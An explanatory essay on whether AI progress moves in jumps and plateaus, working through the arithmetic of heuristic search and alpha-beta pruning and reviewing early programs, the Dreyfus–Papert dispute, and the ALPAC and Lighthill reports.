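# Jumps and plateaus in AI progress, and the comparison with heuristic search

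## How heuristic search works, and the claim about progress drawn from it

Heuristic search is one of the oldest techniques in artificial intelligence (AI). A program looks for a solution by exploring sequences of steps, using rules of thumb called heuristics to choose which options to try first or skip. Heuristics are not guaranteed to be right. Chess programs and theorem provers worked this way in the 1950s, and many programs for puzzles, planning and scheduling still do.

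The behaviour of these programs has suggested the claim that AI itself advances in jumps and plateaus. A better heuristic or method brings a large gain in problem-solving power, progress then stalls, and only a new class of method ends the stall. A class of method is a family of techniques that find solutions in the same basic way, such as tree search with a hand-written evaluation, or deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described the first half of the pattern in the 1960s as "early success followed by unexpected difficulties", a phrase that Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, quotes in order to attack it. Only the historical record can settle whether AI has moved this way, but the arithmetic of search gives a reason to take the idea seriously.

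### Trees of options

The eight-puzzle, a 3-by-3 frame that holds eight numbered tiles and one gap, is an example of a search problem. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Every position allows two, three or four moves, and each move leads to a position with moves of its own, so the possibilities branch like a tree. Korf (1985) describes such problems by a set of states (here, arrangements of the tiles), a set of operators that turn one state into another (the slides), a starting state and one or more goal states. Solving a problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the start to a goal.

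The branching factor, b, is the average number of options at each step. A tree with branching factor b contains b^d sequences of d steps. With three options per step, there are 9 sequences of two steps, 27 of three, and 531,441 of twelve. This exponential growth, called the combinatorial explosion, is the main obstacle in everything that follows.

A heuristic for the puzzle might add up how many squares each tile is from its proper place. Positions with a small sum tend to be near the goal, though the sum is sometimes misleading because a player may have to push one tile out of place to let another through. UMass Dartmouth's *Effective Branching Factor*, a teaching table, shows how much a heuristic can reduce the search. When the shortest solution is twelve moves long, a search without a heuristic generates 364,404 positions, one with a fairly weak heuristic generates 227, and one with a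 better heuristic generates 73. The table also gives the effective branching factor, which is the branching factor that remains after heuristics or pruning have removed options. It falls from 2.78 without a heuristic to 1.24 with the better one.

Even with a branching factor of 1.24, the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves. At fourteen moves the best program needs 113 positions, half as many again as at twelve. After twenty years of such experiments, Newell and Simon generalised the point in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They said that a program that generates only promising options usually branches more slowly, but the explosion is "only postponed".

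Newell and Simon allowed for exceptions in highly structured problems. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a naive program could try one number after another for X. A program with some knowledge of algebra subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. It never has to choose between steps, so its search tree has a branching factor of one. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search is no measure of intelligence, since a system with enough knowledge can go directly to the solution. Chess programs of their day searched trees of up to a million branches, while the strongest grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred.

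### How far ahead a program can look

Nobody knows enough about chess to go directly to a win, and there are too many possible games to search them all. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of paths through the game at about 10^120, and remarked that even a parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search them. A chess program therefore looks only a limited number of moves ahead. It scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that counts the pieces and weighs features such as pawn structure, and chooses the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent.

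How many moves is that? If the program can examine N positions, it can complete the tree down to the depth d at which b^d = N. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

d = log N / log b.

Papert took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position. A program that examines a million positions then reaches a depth of log 1,000,000 / log 30, or about 4.1 moves. (A move here is one turn by one player, which chess programmers call a ply.) Some writers on computer chess prefer an average of 35, which changes the depth only slightly, to 3.9. Papert suggested an average of 7 for checkers, which lets a program that examines a million positions reach about seven moves ahead. A program can therefore search much further ahead in checkers than in chess, even if the programmers are equally skilled.

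Depth grows with the logarithm of N, so doubling N adds log 2 / log b to the depth, whatever N was before. With b = 30, that is about 0.2 of a move, so computer speed must double about five times to add one move of look-ahead.

### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can do far better by skipping parts of the tree that cannot affect its choice of move. Suppose White has two moves, A and B. The program has examined every reply to A and found that White comes out a pawn ahead. It turns to B, and the first reply it tries wins White's queen for nothing. The program can stop examining B there, because A is already the better move, even though Black may have a still stronger reply to B. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. The program keeps and updates two bounds, alpha and beta, on the scores that the two sides can already secure, and it abandons a line as soon as its score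 falls outside them.

In a search two moves deep, with 30 moves and 30 replies to each, the full tree has 900 end positions. If the program happens to try White's best move first, and happens to try Black's refutation first for each of the others, it examines only 59: 30 replies to the best move and one reply to each of the remaining 29. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the general result, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975. With ideal ordering, a search d moves deep with b moves available at each position examines b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 end positions, where the brackets mean d/2 rounded up and d/2 rounded down.

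| Moves ahead (b = 30) | End positions without pruning | End positions with alpha-beta and ideal ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729,000,000 | 53,999 |
| 8 | 656,100,000,000 | 1,619,999 |

Halving the exponent reduces the effective branching factor to about the square root of b, here 5.5. With 5.5 in place of 30, the depth formula gives 8.1 moves for the million positions. The exact depth is slightly lower, because seven moves require 836,999 positions and eight require the 1.6 million in the table. Still, look-ahead has roughly doubled on the same machine. To get from four moves to eight without pruning, the program would need a computer 810,000 times as fast, or about 20 doublings of speed. If speed doubles every two years, changing a few lines of code has deepened the search as much as forty years of hardware improvements would.

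Alpha-beta itself is exact. It discards only moves that provably cannot affect the outcome of the search, so the program chooses a move of the same value as it would without pruning. Edwards and Hart (1961) nevertheless titled their paper *The Alpha-Beta Heuristic*, and Minsky's usage would support them, since he applied "heuristic" to any method that improves problem solving and warned against treating it as the opposite of "foolproof". On the narrower definition above, the heuristic part is the order in which the program tries the moves, and this distinction matters for the later argument. With the worst possible ordering alpha-beta saves nothing, as the University of St Andrews' *Theoretical Results* notes, and with good rules of thumb the saving lies somewhere between nothing and the full square root.

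The rules of thumb for ordering moves turned out to be rather simple. Marsland lists several. Captures go first, starting with those that take the most valuable piece, because a capture often refutes a bad move. A move that has just refuted one line goes to the front in the next, since it may refute that too. By 1995 Netlib's *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* could describe the ordering in real chess programs as almost perfect.

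In another kind of pruning, called forward pruning, the program drops moves that merely look unpromising. If it kept only the ten best-looking moves in each position, it could search six moves ahead by examining a million positions, even without alpha-beta. But unlike with alpha-beta, the program has no proof that the dropped moves are harmless, and one of them may be the key move. Marsland judged most such methods unreliable and advised against them.

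### A gain that comes once

Better move ordering cannot reduce the number of positions searched to its square root a second time, because Knuth and Moore's count is also a lower bound for alpha-beta search. Once the ordering is nearly perfect, improving it further can help only slightly. Further progress then requires faster hardware, a better evaluation function, or a departure from exact search.

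With an effective branching factor of 5.5, each doubling of hardware speed still adds about 0.4 of a move to the search depth. If speed doubles every two years, the program gains a full move roughly every five years. This is slow compared with the four moves gained from alpha-beta, and might look like a stall to someone used to that jump, but it is twice the pace before alpha-beta, when each doubling added only 0.2 of a move. The arithmetic therefore supports a weaker claim than the popular one, namely that a large gain is followed by slow, steady improvement for as long as hardware keeps improving exponentially. If hardware instead improved by a fixed amount each year, the yearly gain in depth would shrink towards zero. Only matches between programs can show how much each extra move of look-ahead improves play.

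Some heuristics give only a one-time gain. Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001), in *Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A\**, analysed a standard algorithm for puzzles and concluded, against the conventional wisdom, that in the limit of deep searches a heuristic reduces the effective depth of the search by a constant and leaves the branching factor unchanged. This does not contradict the eight-puzzle table, where the effective branching factor falls sharply, because that table stops at fourteen moves. If the constant is k and the branching factor is b, a budget of N positions reaches a depth of log N / log b + k. The program gains k steps once, and each later doubling of speed adds the same depth as it would without the heuristic. Alpha-beta with good ordering increases both the depth reached and the depth that each later doubling adds.

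The forty-year figure compares a program without pruning to one with ideal ordering, and no programmer made that whole improvement at once. According to Marsland, researchers knew by 1958 that pruning was possible. Some early versions kept only one of the two bounds and so missed part of the saving, and further refinements arrived in the late 1970s. On the other hand, people could have noticed the idea some time before anybody used it. *Alpha Beta*, a page on a chess-programming site, quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as saying that this kind of pruning characterises human play and that Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and other early chess programmers had overlooked it. A record of actual programs might therefore show gradual improvement over a decade or two where the formula shows a sudden jump.

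### Flat regions, and research as a search

Tree search can explain slow progress after a gain more easily than it can explain no progress at all. To explain the latter, Minsky's paper contains a second mechanism that doesn't involve exponential trees.

When a machine has many adjustable inputs and one output, a score, but no description of how they are connected, the obvious way to raise the score is hill-climbing. This method varies each input slightly to find the direction of steepest improvement, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. It is attractive because the number of trials per step grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so adding inputs does not by itself cause a combinatorial explosion.

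Hill-climbing can get stuck on a minor peak, but Minsky thought that on really difficult problems the more basic trouble is usually finding any significant peak at all. A small change to an input tends to make either no difference to the score or a very large one, so the landscape consists mostly of flat areas separated by cliffs. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon". Small steps on a mesa provide no information, so the search wanders, and a useful step would have to be so large that it would no longer count as climbing.

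A combination lock with four dials is an extreme case. It has 10,000 settings, and it stays shut whether three digits are correct or none. If each dial clicked on reaching its correct digit, forty trials would be enough. The clicks turn a mesa into a slope without changing the combination. Minsky allowed for this when he added that hill-climbing might become feasible again under a different "heuristic connection", his loose term for whatever structure a searcher uses to judge which trials are similar.

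Suppose the inputs are design choices in an AI program and the score is its result on some test. Research then looks like a search over methods, in which long flat stretches of tinkering alternate with sudden ascents. Newell and Simon come close to this picture when they discuss a puzzle about a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board. A program with what they call heavenly patience could try every arrangement. It could instead represent the problem in terms of colour. The missing corners are the same colour, and each tile must cover one square of each colour, so no covering exists. The new representation makes it unnecessary to search through arrangements. But Newell and Simon suggest that the problem solver may only have moved the search from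 a space of solutions to a space of representations.

The analogy between research and heuristic search is weaker than it looks. But if research is a search of that second kind, a field might exhaust the gains available from one representation and then stall until researchers find another.

The depth formula works for chess because the legal moves can be counted. Nobody can count the neighbours of a research idea, so there is no b from which to calculate how long a stall should last. Researchers also see more than a score. Newell and Simon point out that nobody has to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover to learn that it has failed to overcome the explosion, because looking inside the program after a few runs reveals the flaw. The landscape also changes over time, so a method that failed on one decade's computers may succeed on the next decade's even though the method itself has not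 changed. Finally, Newell and Simon had in mind a searcher that does one thing at a time, but a research field has many groups working in different places, and one group can be stuck on a mesa while others are still making progress.

So the analogy makes jumps and plateaus in research conceivable without making them probable. In a stall of the tree-search kind, more computing power always brings some progress, though not much, whereas on a mesa it may bring none until somebody takes a long step. A record of progress during a period of fast hardware growth could be used to tell the two kinds of stall apart.

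### Three claims in one

The claim about AI progress has three parts: gains are large and sudden, stalls follow them, and only a new class of method ends a stall. Each could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

Testing the statement about sudden gains requires a measure of suddenness. A jump is a gain in one step that would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress. Studies that count historical discontinuities in technology use the same measure. On the assumptions above, the step from no pruning to ideal pruning equalled forty years of progress at the earlier rate, so it counts as a jump. A rate change is a lasting rise or fall in the speed of progress with no single large step. After ten years, a rate change may have advanced a field as far as a jump would have, and people looking back often confuse the two.

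A stall, or plateau, is a period in which the best result on a fixed measure barely improves although people keep working on it. If researchers or funders lost interest in the problem, flat results are not evidence that the methods reached their limits. Scores can also flatten because they are near the benchmark's maximum, whether or not the systems are still improving, which is called saturation.

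The statement about new classes of method is the hardest to test because it easily becomes true by definition. When a field stalls for ten years and then moves again, somebody must have done something differently. If "new class of method" just means whatever ended the stall, then a new class of method ends every stall that ends. No historical case could then count against the statement, so none can support it either.

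The remedy is a criterion that a judge can apply to a description of the method without knowing its results. Newell and Simon's account of problem solving suggests one. They describe a problem solver as generating candidates, testing them, and using information about the problem to generate better ones. By this criterion, a method belongs to a new class if it generates different candidates or gets the information that guides its choice among them from a different source. A method that does the same thing faster, in a better order, on more hardware or with fewer mistakes belongs to the old class.

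By this criterion, the argument from colours on the checkerboard belongs to a new class, because it examines counts of colours where the old method examined arrangements of tiles. A chess program that recognised good moves from a large store of patterns would also belong to a new class. (Newell and Simon thought that master-level play might need some 50,000 patterns.) Alpha-beta does not belong to a new class, because it searches the same sequences of moves with the same evaluation function and skips some of them. Yet its gain was equivalent to 20 doublings of computer speed. So a jump can happen within a class, and a large gain does not prove that an idea is fundamentally new.

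By the same criterion, a stall that ended while both answers stayed the same would refute the statement. Faster hardware could end a stall in this way. Papert suspected that the early chess programs played badly in part because they were full of programming errors, which no one had found because the programs had played too few games. Where he was right, debugging would also have ended the stall without changing either answer.

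Some programs are hard to classify. Suppose a program keeps its old tree search but replaces its hand-written evaluation with one learned from examples. The program belongs to a new class under this criterion because its source of guidance has changed, even though half of its machinery is old. Someone might reasonably put the boundary between classes elsewhere, but they should choose it before looking at the graph.

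### Rival accounts, and the choice of scale

The claim has at least three alternatives. The simplest is that progress is steady. Papert defended this view against Dreyfus, holding that the observed performance of programs was improving steadily and asking how anyone who spoke of stagnation had measured progress. Another is that AI undergoes rate changes, in which progress permanently speeds up or slows down without jumping between levels.

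The remaining alternative is consistent with much of the claim. Perhaps every method follows an S-curve, with progress that is slow at first, then steep, then flat. If each new method takes off before the last one has flattened, the best result to date can climb quite smoothly even though every method eventually stalls. A plateau would then appear in the results of any single method but not in the best results across all methods. To decide between this alternative and the original claim, one has to check whether the best result across all methods stops improving before the next method arrives.

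The choice of scale comes before any such comparison and can accidentally decide its result. In an invented example, a program carries out tasks step by step, and its error rate halves each year.

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Steps carried out correctly | Twenty-step tasks finished without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 20 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 90% | 12.2% |
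| 4 | 5 | 95% | 35.8% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 97.5% | 60.3% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 98.75% | 77.8% |

The errors halve every year, so by that measure progress is perfectly even. The share of correct steps rises by 20 points, then 10, then 5, and by hardly more than one in the sixth year, which looks like a plateau but is really saturation. The share of finished tasks rises by about one point in the second year and by eleven in the third. At the second year's rate, those eleven points would have taken more than nine years, so year 3 contains a jump by the definition above. Converting the last column into errors per hundred steps makes that jump disappear. Like the silent lock, all-or-nothing scoring hides improvement until nearly everything is right.

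The Elo rating, the usual scale of playing strength in chess, is less arbitrary than some scales because a given difference in rating always implies the same expected score. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent, whether the two are beginners or masters. The scale has no upper limit, so it does not saturate as a percentage does, but it only measures players relative to one another.

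Not all jumps are artefacts of scoring. The step from no pruning to ideal pruning equals about forty years of hardware progress, whether measured by search depth or by the computing power that would have had the same effect. It adds four moves of depth, where hardware had been adding a tenth of a move per year, or the equivalent of 20 doublings of computing power, where hardware had been adding half a doubling per year. By contrast, the invented jump in year 3 disappears when errors are counted.

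## The first heuristic programs, and the dispute over whether they stalled

Less than ten years after the first heuristic programs ran, people were arguing about whether AI had stalled. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that one branch of the field after another had started well and then got stuck. Papert denied this in a 1968 reply. Both relied largely on the same few programs, most of which proved theorems or played board games.

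### The Logic Theorist and Wang's program

Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems from an early chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. These theorems need little more than "or", "not" and "implies".

The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first tried substitution, which means replacing the variables in an axiom or known theorem with other expressions until the result matches the goal. Suppose the goal is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". One axiom is "(A or A) implies A". Replacing A with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" is another way of writing "p implies not-p", and the proof is complete.

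When substitution failed, the program replaced the goal with a subproblem. If the goal was q and the program had a theorem of the form "p implies q", it could try to prove p instead. If the goal was "p implies r" and it had "p implies q", it could try to prove "q implies r". Subproblems led to further subproblems, so the search branched. The program gave up when it ran out of time or memory.

*Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) traces the program's versions. Simon's family and students acted out the first version by hand, each playing one component. The second produced its first machine proof in August 1956, on a computer at the RAND Corporation, and went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. It could use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had not proved itself. For one theorem, it found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's. Its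 makers knew that its methods could not prove one of the 14 theorems it failed on, theorem 2.13, however long it ran.

In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without using any rules of thumb. His method takes a theorem apart one connective at a time, and it proves theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", in a few steps. The program keeps a list of assumptions and a list of conclusions, and it has to show that whenever all the assumptions hold, at least one conclusion holds. It starts with no assumptions and the whole theorem as its only conclusion. An "or" among the conclusions splits into two conclusions, in this case p and not-not-not-p. A formula that begins with "not" loses the "not" and moves to the other list. So not-not-not-p becomes the assumption not-not-p, which becomes the conclusion not-p, which becomes the assumption p. The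 theorem is then proved, because p is on both lists.

Every step removes a connective, so the procedure always ends, and its answer is always right. Some steps split a problem into two, and the program must solve both, so the work can still explode for long formulas, though the formulas in *Principia* are short.

By the criterion in the previous section, Wang's program belongs to a new class of method, because it generates lists of formulas, whereas the Logic Theorist generated chains of theorems. But it hardly ended a plateau, since it arrived about two years after the first machine proof. It also saturated the test by proving all 52 theorems. The gain came from dropping heuristics, which fits poorly with the view that better heuristics drive progress.

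### The General Problem Solver and Gelernter's geometry program

Newell, Shaw and Simon saw the Logic Theorist as a model of human thinking, so they asked people to solve logic problems aloud and looked for strategies that the program lacked. The main one was means-ends analysis, which became the core of their General Problem Solver, or GPS. GPS compares its current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If it cannot apply the operation yet, making it applicable becomes a subgoal. For example, someone who wants to be in another city needs to reduce a distance. A train does that, but boarding it requires a ticket, so buying a ticket becomes a subgoal.

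GPS soon solved the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The next few years went less well. Dreyfus quotes a 1962 paper in which Newell reviewed the difficulties of organising such programs and admitted that most remained at least partly unsolved. Dreyfus also noticed that people had done some of the thinking in advance. For logic problems, GPS had a planning method that first ignored small changes, such as swapping the two sides of an "or", and concentrated on large ones. The makers of GPS had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones.

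Development of GPS continued until the late 1960s. By then it could handle eleven kinds of task, but it had not become much more powerful. Most of the tasks were puzzles about as hard as the river crossing, and for each one a person still had to list the differences that mattered and the operations that reduced them. Means-ends analysis continued to be used in programs that planned the actions of robots.

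Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, written at IBM, had an equally promising start. Papert traces it to 1956, when Minsky proposed some simple rules for proving theorems in Euclid's geometry and tried them by hand on the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. School textbooks usually prove this by drawing an extra line, but Minsky's rules led to a proof that needs none. If AB equals AC, triangle ABC is congruent to its mirror image ACB, so angle B equals angle C. Papert says that by 1958 Gelernter's program was using these rules to prove theorems that would trouble many high-school students. One was that a line through the midpoints of a trapezoid's diagonals, extended until it meets a side, cuts that side in half.

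Gelernter's geometry program kept its search small by storing a diagram as a set of coordinates and discarding any subgoal that was plainly false in it. In 1960 Gelernter predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Dreyfus could find no more striking example of a success that nobody followed up.

### Checkers and chess to 1967

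Arthur Samuel's checkers program searched a tree of moves and scored the final positions with an evaluation function. To learn, it compared the function's direct score for a position with the score from a search several moves deep, then adjusted the function's weights to bring the two closer together. By 1955 it played what Samuel called a fairly interesting game, and in 1962 it beat a strong human player. But in 1966 two of the world's best players, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, won all eight of their games against it.

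Early chess programs did worse. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. A year later Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played on the full board. It considered seven plausible moves in each position and looked four moves ahead, which makes 7^4, or 2,401, lines of play. Newell, Shaw and Simon published a more elaborate program in 1958. They wrote that it was not yet fully debugged, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. In 1963 they judged all three programs about equally mediocre.

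In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

### Dreyfus's argument

Dreyfus wrote his paper for RAND, where Newell, Shaw and Simon had done much of their work. He saw a recurrent pattern in the field of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". In game playing, he wrote, nine years of work since the Los Alamos chess program had produced a machine that played poorly on a full board instead of a small one. In problem solving, he pointed to the Logic Theorist and the troubles of GPS that followed, and to Gelernter's work.

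Translation was his model case. Researchers had built mechanical dictionaries by 1954, and many of them thought a working translator would soon follow. Ten years later, after the government had spent about 16 million dollars, no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context. He thought pattern recognition was different because it had never had any simple early successes. Some programs could read hand-sent Morse code or hand-printed letters, but people had to tell most of them which features to look for. In 1957 one researcher promised versatile reading machines within two years, and in 1959 another quoted an estimate of five years.

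Dreyfus thought that these failures had a common cause. His example was a chess player who, thinking aloud, notices an undefended rook and only then works through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Programs can count out, so they succeed in games, or parts of games, where that is enough, and fail where a player needs a sense of the whole board to avoid the combinatorial explosion. In his view, early success gave way to failure because researchers naturally began with the tasks that counting out can handle.

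He found a similar gap in the other fields. People solving a problem can tell what is essential in it, whereas programmers had to supply that distinction to GPS by hand. People also tolerate ambiguity in language. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought the number of such facts was effectively infinite, and dismissed the idea of giving a machine an encyclopedia of them.

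Dreyfus asked whether progress was slowing down or facing a barrier. Intelligence might be a continuum like velocity, where further progress gets harder and harder near the speed of light, or there might be a discontinuity, as for a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. Dreyfus held that there was a discontinuity. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas and predicted how far digital computers would get in each.

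| Area | Dreyfus's examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memory games, word-by-word translation, trial and error | Good |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, theorems in fields with a decision procedure | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, theorems in fields without a decision procedure | Small |

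Dreyfus argued that significant progress in the non-formal and complex formal areas would require an entirely different kind of computer, perhaps one more like the brain. This is a stronger claim than that AI advances by jumps and plateaus, because he thought the digital machine itself was the obstacle and no new class of program could end the stall.

### Papert's reply

Papert's memo is rude and often funny, and its best points concern evidence. Dreyfus openly measured progress by comparing what programs did with what their makers had hoped for. But a field can progress quickly and still fall short of everyone's hopes. Simon's chess prediction failed badly, which shows that he was too optimistic but not whether programs were getting better.

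The evidence was also old. According to Papert, nearly all the programs that Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early papers. Papert listed newer ones. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English, Thomas Evans's solved the geometric analogy puzzles found in intelligence tests, and Adolfo Guzman's worked out which lines in a drawing belonged to which solid object. These programs show that researchers were still producing new results, but not that anyone had overcome the old difficulties, since each took on a new task and none played chess or translated Russian.

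Papert had stronger evidence on chess. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could "play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play against Richard Greenblatt's new program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. The program also won games in human tournaments that year. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That was fair, but his paper had used the fact as a sign that the boundary was near.

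Greenblatt's program picked out plausible moves, searched ahead and scored the positions it reached, as Bernstein's had done ten years earlier, so by the previous section's criterion it used the old class of method. Greenblatt had a faster computer, much better tools for finding errors, and a program designed so that people could easily understand and change it. A plateau in chess of roughly ten years therefore ended without a new class of method, which counts against the claim that only a new class can end one. A match played by telegraph in 1966 and 1967 also counts against it. A program from Moscow beat an American one by three points to one using less selective heuristics. It examined every legal move to a fixed depth, while the American program examined only the plausible ones.

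Papert suspected that bugs had held the early chess programs back, and Moews and Shrager have since lent this some support by finding bugs in another early program, the Logic Theorist. When they ran its 1956 version on a computer, apparently for the first time, it went into an endless loop, trying to replace a variable with an expression that contained the same variable. A teaching version published in 1963 contains a faulty rule of inference, which "proves" the unprovable theorem 2.13. Some early bugs existed because nobody in the field yet knew the correct method. Moews and Shrager explain that matching two expressions correctly, when both contain free variables, requires a procedure called unification, which most people credit to a 1965 paper.

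Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the programs of the day had reached the limits of their machines, a machine a thousand or a million times as large might do better. Dreyfus's account of checkers shows how little he had calculated. He put checkers among the simple formal games because a program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With Papert's average of seven legal moves per position, that makes 7^20, or about 80 quadrillion, lines. A computer examining a million a second would need some 2,500 years. So checkers programs rely on partial search, as chess programs do, and the simple and complex formal areas differ only in degree.

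Papert's last argument is the weakest. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and their successors solved specialised problems in metallurgy or control. He argued that an outsider who looks only for better aeroplanes may mistake this maturity for stagnation. This can happen, but a field that is stuck also produces specialised papers and few better machines, and Papert offered no way to tell the two apart. He also gave no figures for the steady progress he claimed.

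### What happened later in each field

Papert was clearly right about games. Chess programs kept improving on digital machines and eventually beat the world champion, though thirty years after Simon's deadline. Dreyfus's question about the continuum therefore has a fairly clear answer for games. Deeper search on faster computers kept producing better play, whereas the man in the tree would have got no closer to the moon by climbing faster.

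Little happened in checkers for about two decades after the late 1960s, until Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook, begun in 1989, won the world title in 1994. Many researchers believed that Samuel had already dealt with the game, and few worked on it, so the apparent plateau is very weak evidence about the limits of his methods.

Dreyfus was more accurate about general problem solving. GPS never became the general system its makers had hoped for, because people still had to structure each problem beforehand. In theorem proving, by contrast, Wang's success began a long line of programs that resembled human reasoning less and less. Geometry fits the jumps-and-plateaus claim fairly well. In the late 1970s the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün found a way to turn many geometric theorems into polynomial equations and check them by algebra. Programs based on his method proved hundreds of theorems, some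 far harder than Gelernter's. The method belongs to a new class because it manipulates equations, whereas Gelernter's program looked for chains of congruent triangles. As in checkers, though, few people had worked on the problem in between.

Dreyfus was right that pattern recognition was harder than it looked, and it stayed hard for decades, but the print reader was a poor example. Papert replied that the obstacle was cost, because a machine had to read more cheaply than a typist, and by 1968 several dozen kinds of print reader were already on sale. He added that the moon project, which Dreyfus had used as a contrast, had about 10,000 times the budget. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, two researchers whom Dreyfus quotes, were closer to right about the deeper difficulty than either he or Papert. They had written that the most important unsolved problem was getting programs to generate their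 own features. Dreyfus thought even this too optimistic, because one program already generated its own features to some extent and he still expected recognition to remain rigid. But programs that learn their own features eventually transformed the field.

Those programs run on digital computers, so the kind of machine was not the barrier. Dreyfus had granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain by solving the equations that describe it, but he ruled this out in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. The neural networks that succeeded replace explicit step-by-step rules with large amounts of numerical calculation, though they do not simulate real brains in the way he described. He was right that the rule-based methods of his day would not be enough for language and vision, but he overestimated how much of the machine would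 have to change.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Translation is Dreyfus's strongest case. It began in January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that used a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules to translate more than sixty Russian sentences. The agencies funding the research grew impatient, and in 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. In its 1966 report, the committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no prospect of useful results soon. It recommended funding basic linguistics and tools to help human translators.

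The committee also compared recent machine translations with the output of the 1954 demonstration, and found the older samples more readable. The demonstration's organisers had chosen sentences that suited the program's tiny vocabulary, whereas the later programs were given ordinary scientific articles. Because the task had changed along with the programs, the comparison is better evidence that the 1954 result was misleading than that machine translation had got worse.

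Firmer signs suggest that results had stalled before the field lost its funding. Bar-Hillel had given up on fully automatic high-quality translation by 1960. Anthony Oettinger, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, called the outlook grim in 1963, and his laboratory at Harvard dropped its work on Russian. Both men had worked on the programs themselves, and the research was still generously funded when they lost confidence in it.

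After 1966 American funding for machine translation fell to very little for about a decade, so the record from then on is much harder to interpret. Some work continued, and the US Air Force began using a commercial system called Systran in 1970. The European Commission adopted it in 1976. These systems used ever larger dictionaries and more rules to give readers a rough idea of a text. Around 1990 a group at IBM built a program that used millions of sentences of Canadian parliamentary debate, in English and French, to learn which words and phrases tend to translate which. This was a new class of method, because its guidance came from examples instead of hand-written rules, and later translation systems developed from it. Dreyfus quotes Bar-Hillel as saying that no machine would consistently translate well unless it could learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Bar-Hillel was right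 about that, but he was wrong to think that nobody could ever supply a machine with the knowledge his pen example required, because a program can pick up a great deal of it from text without anyone writing it down.

Dreyfus also argued that a program would go in a circle when interpreting language, because each word gets its meaning from the context and the context consists of words. Papert replied with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet any schoolchild can solve the equations. He admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem, and his example leaves open where a program should get its knowledge of toy boxes.

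### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. In his report, published in 1973, he praised practical automation and computer models in psychology and brain research, but he was scathing about the work meant to connect them, chiefly the building of general-purpose robots. He concluded that discoveries in AI had nowhere had the major impact that researchers had promised. He blamed this mainly on their failure to grasp the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Methods that worked in a small, artificial world broke down when the number of facts grew.

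Researchers almost certainly knew about the combinatorial explosion, since Minsky had written about it twelve years before. Lighthill's stronger point was that knowing about it had not helped them get round it. He allowed that programs could do well when their designers put in a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject. He rated the best chess programs at the level of an experienced amateur, a milder judgment than Dreyfus's, and the programs had improved since Dreyfus's paper.

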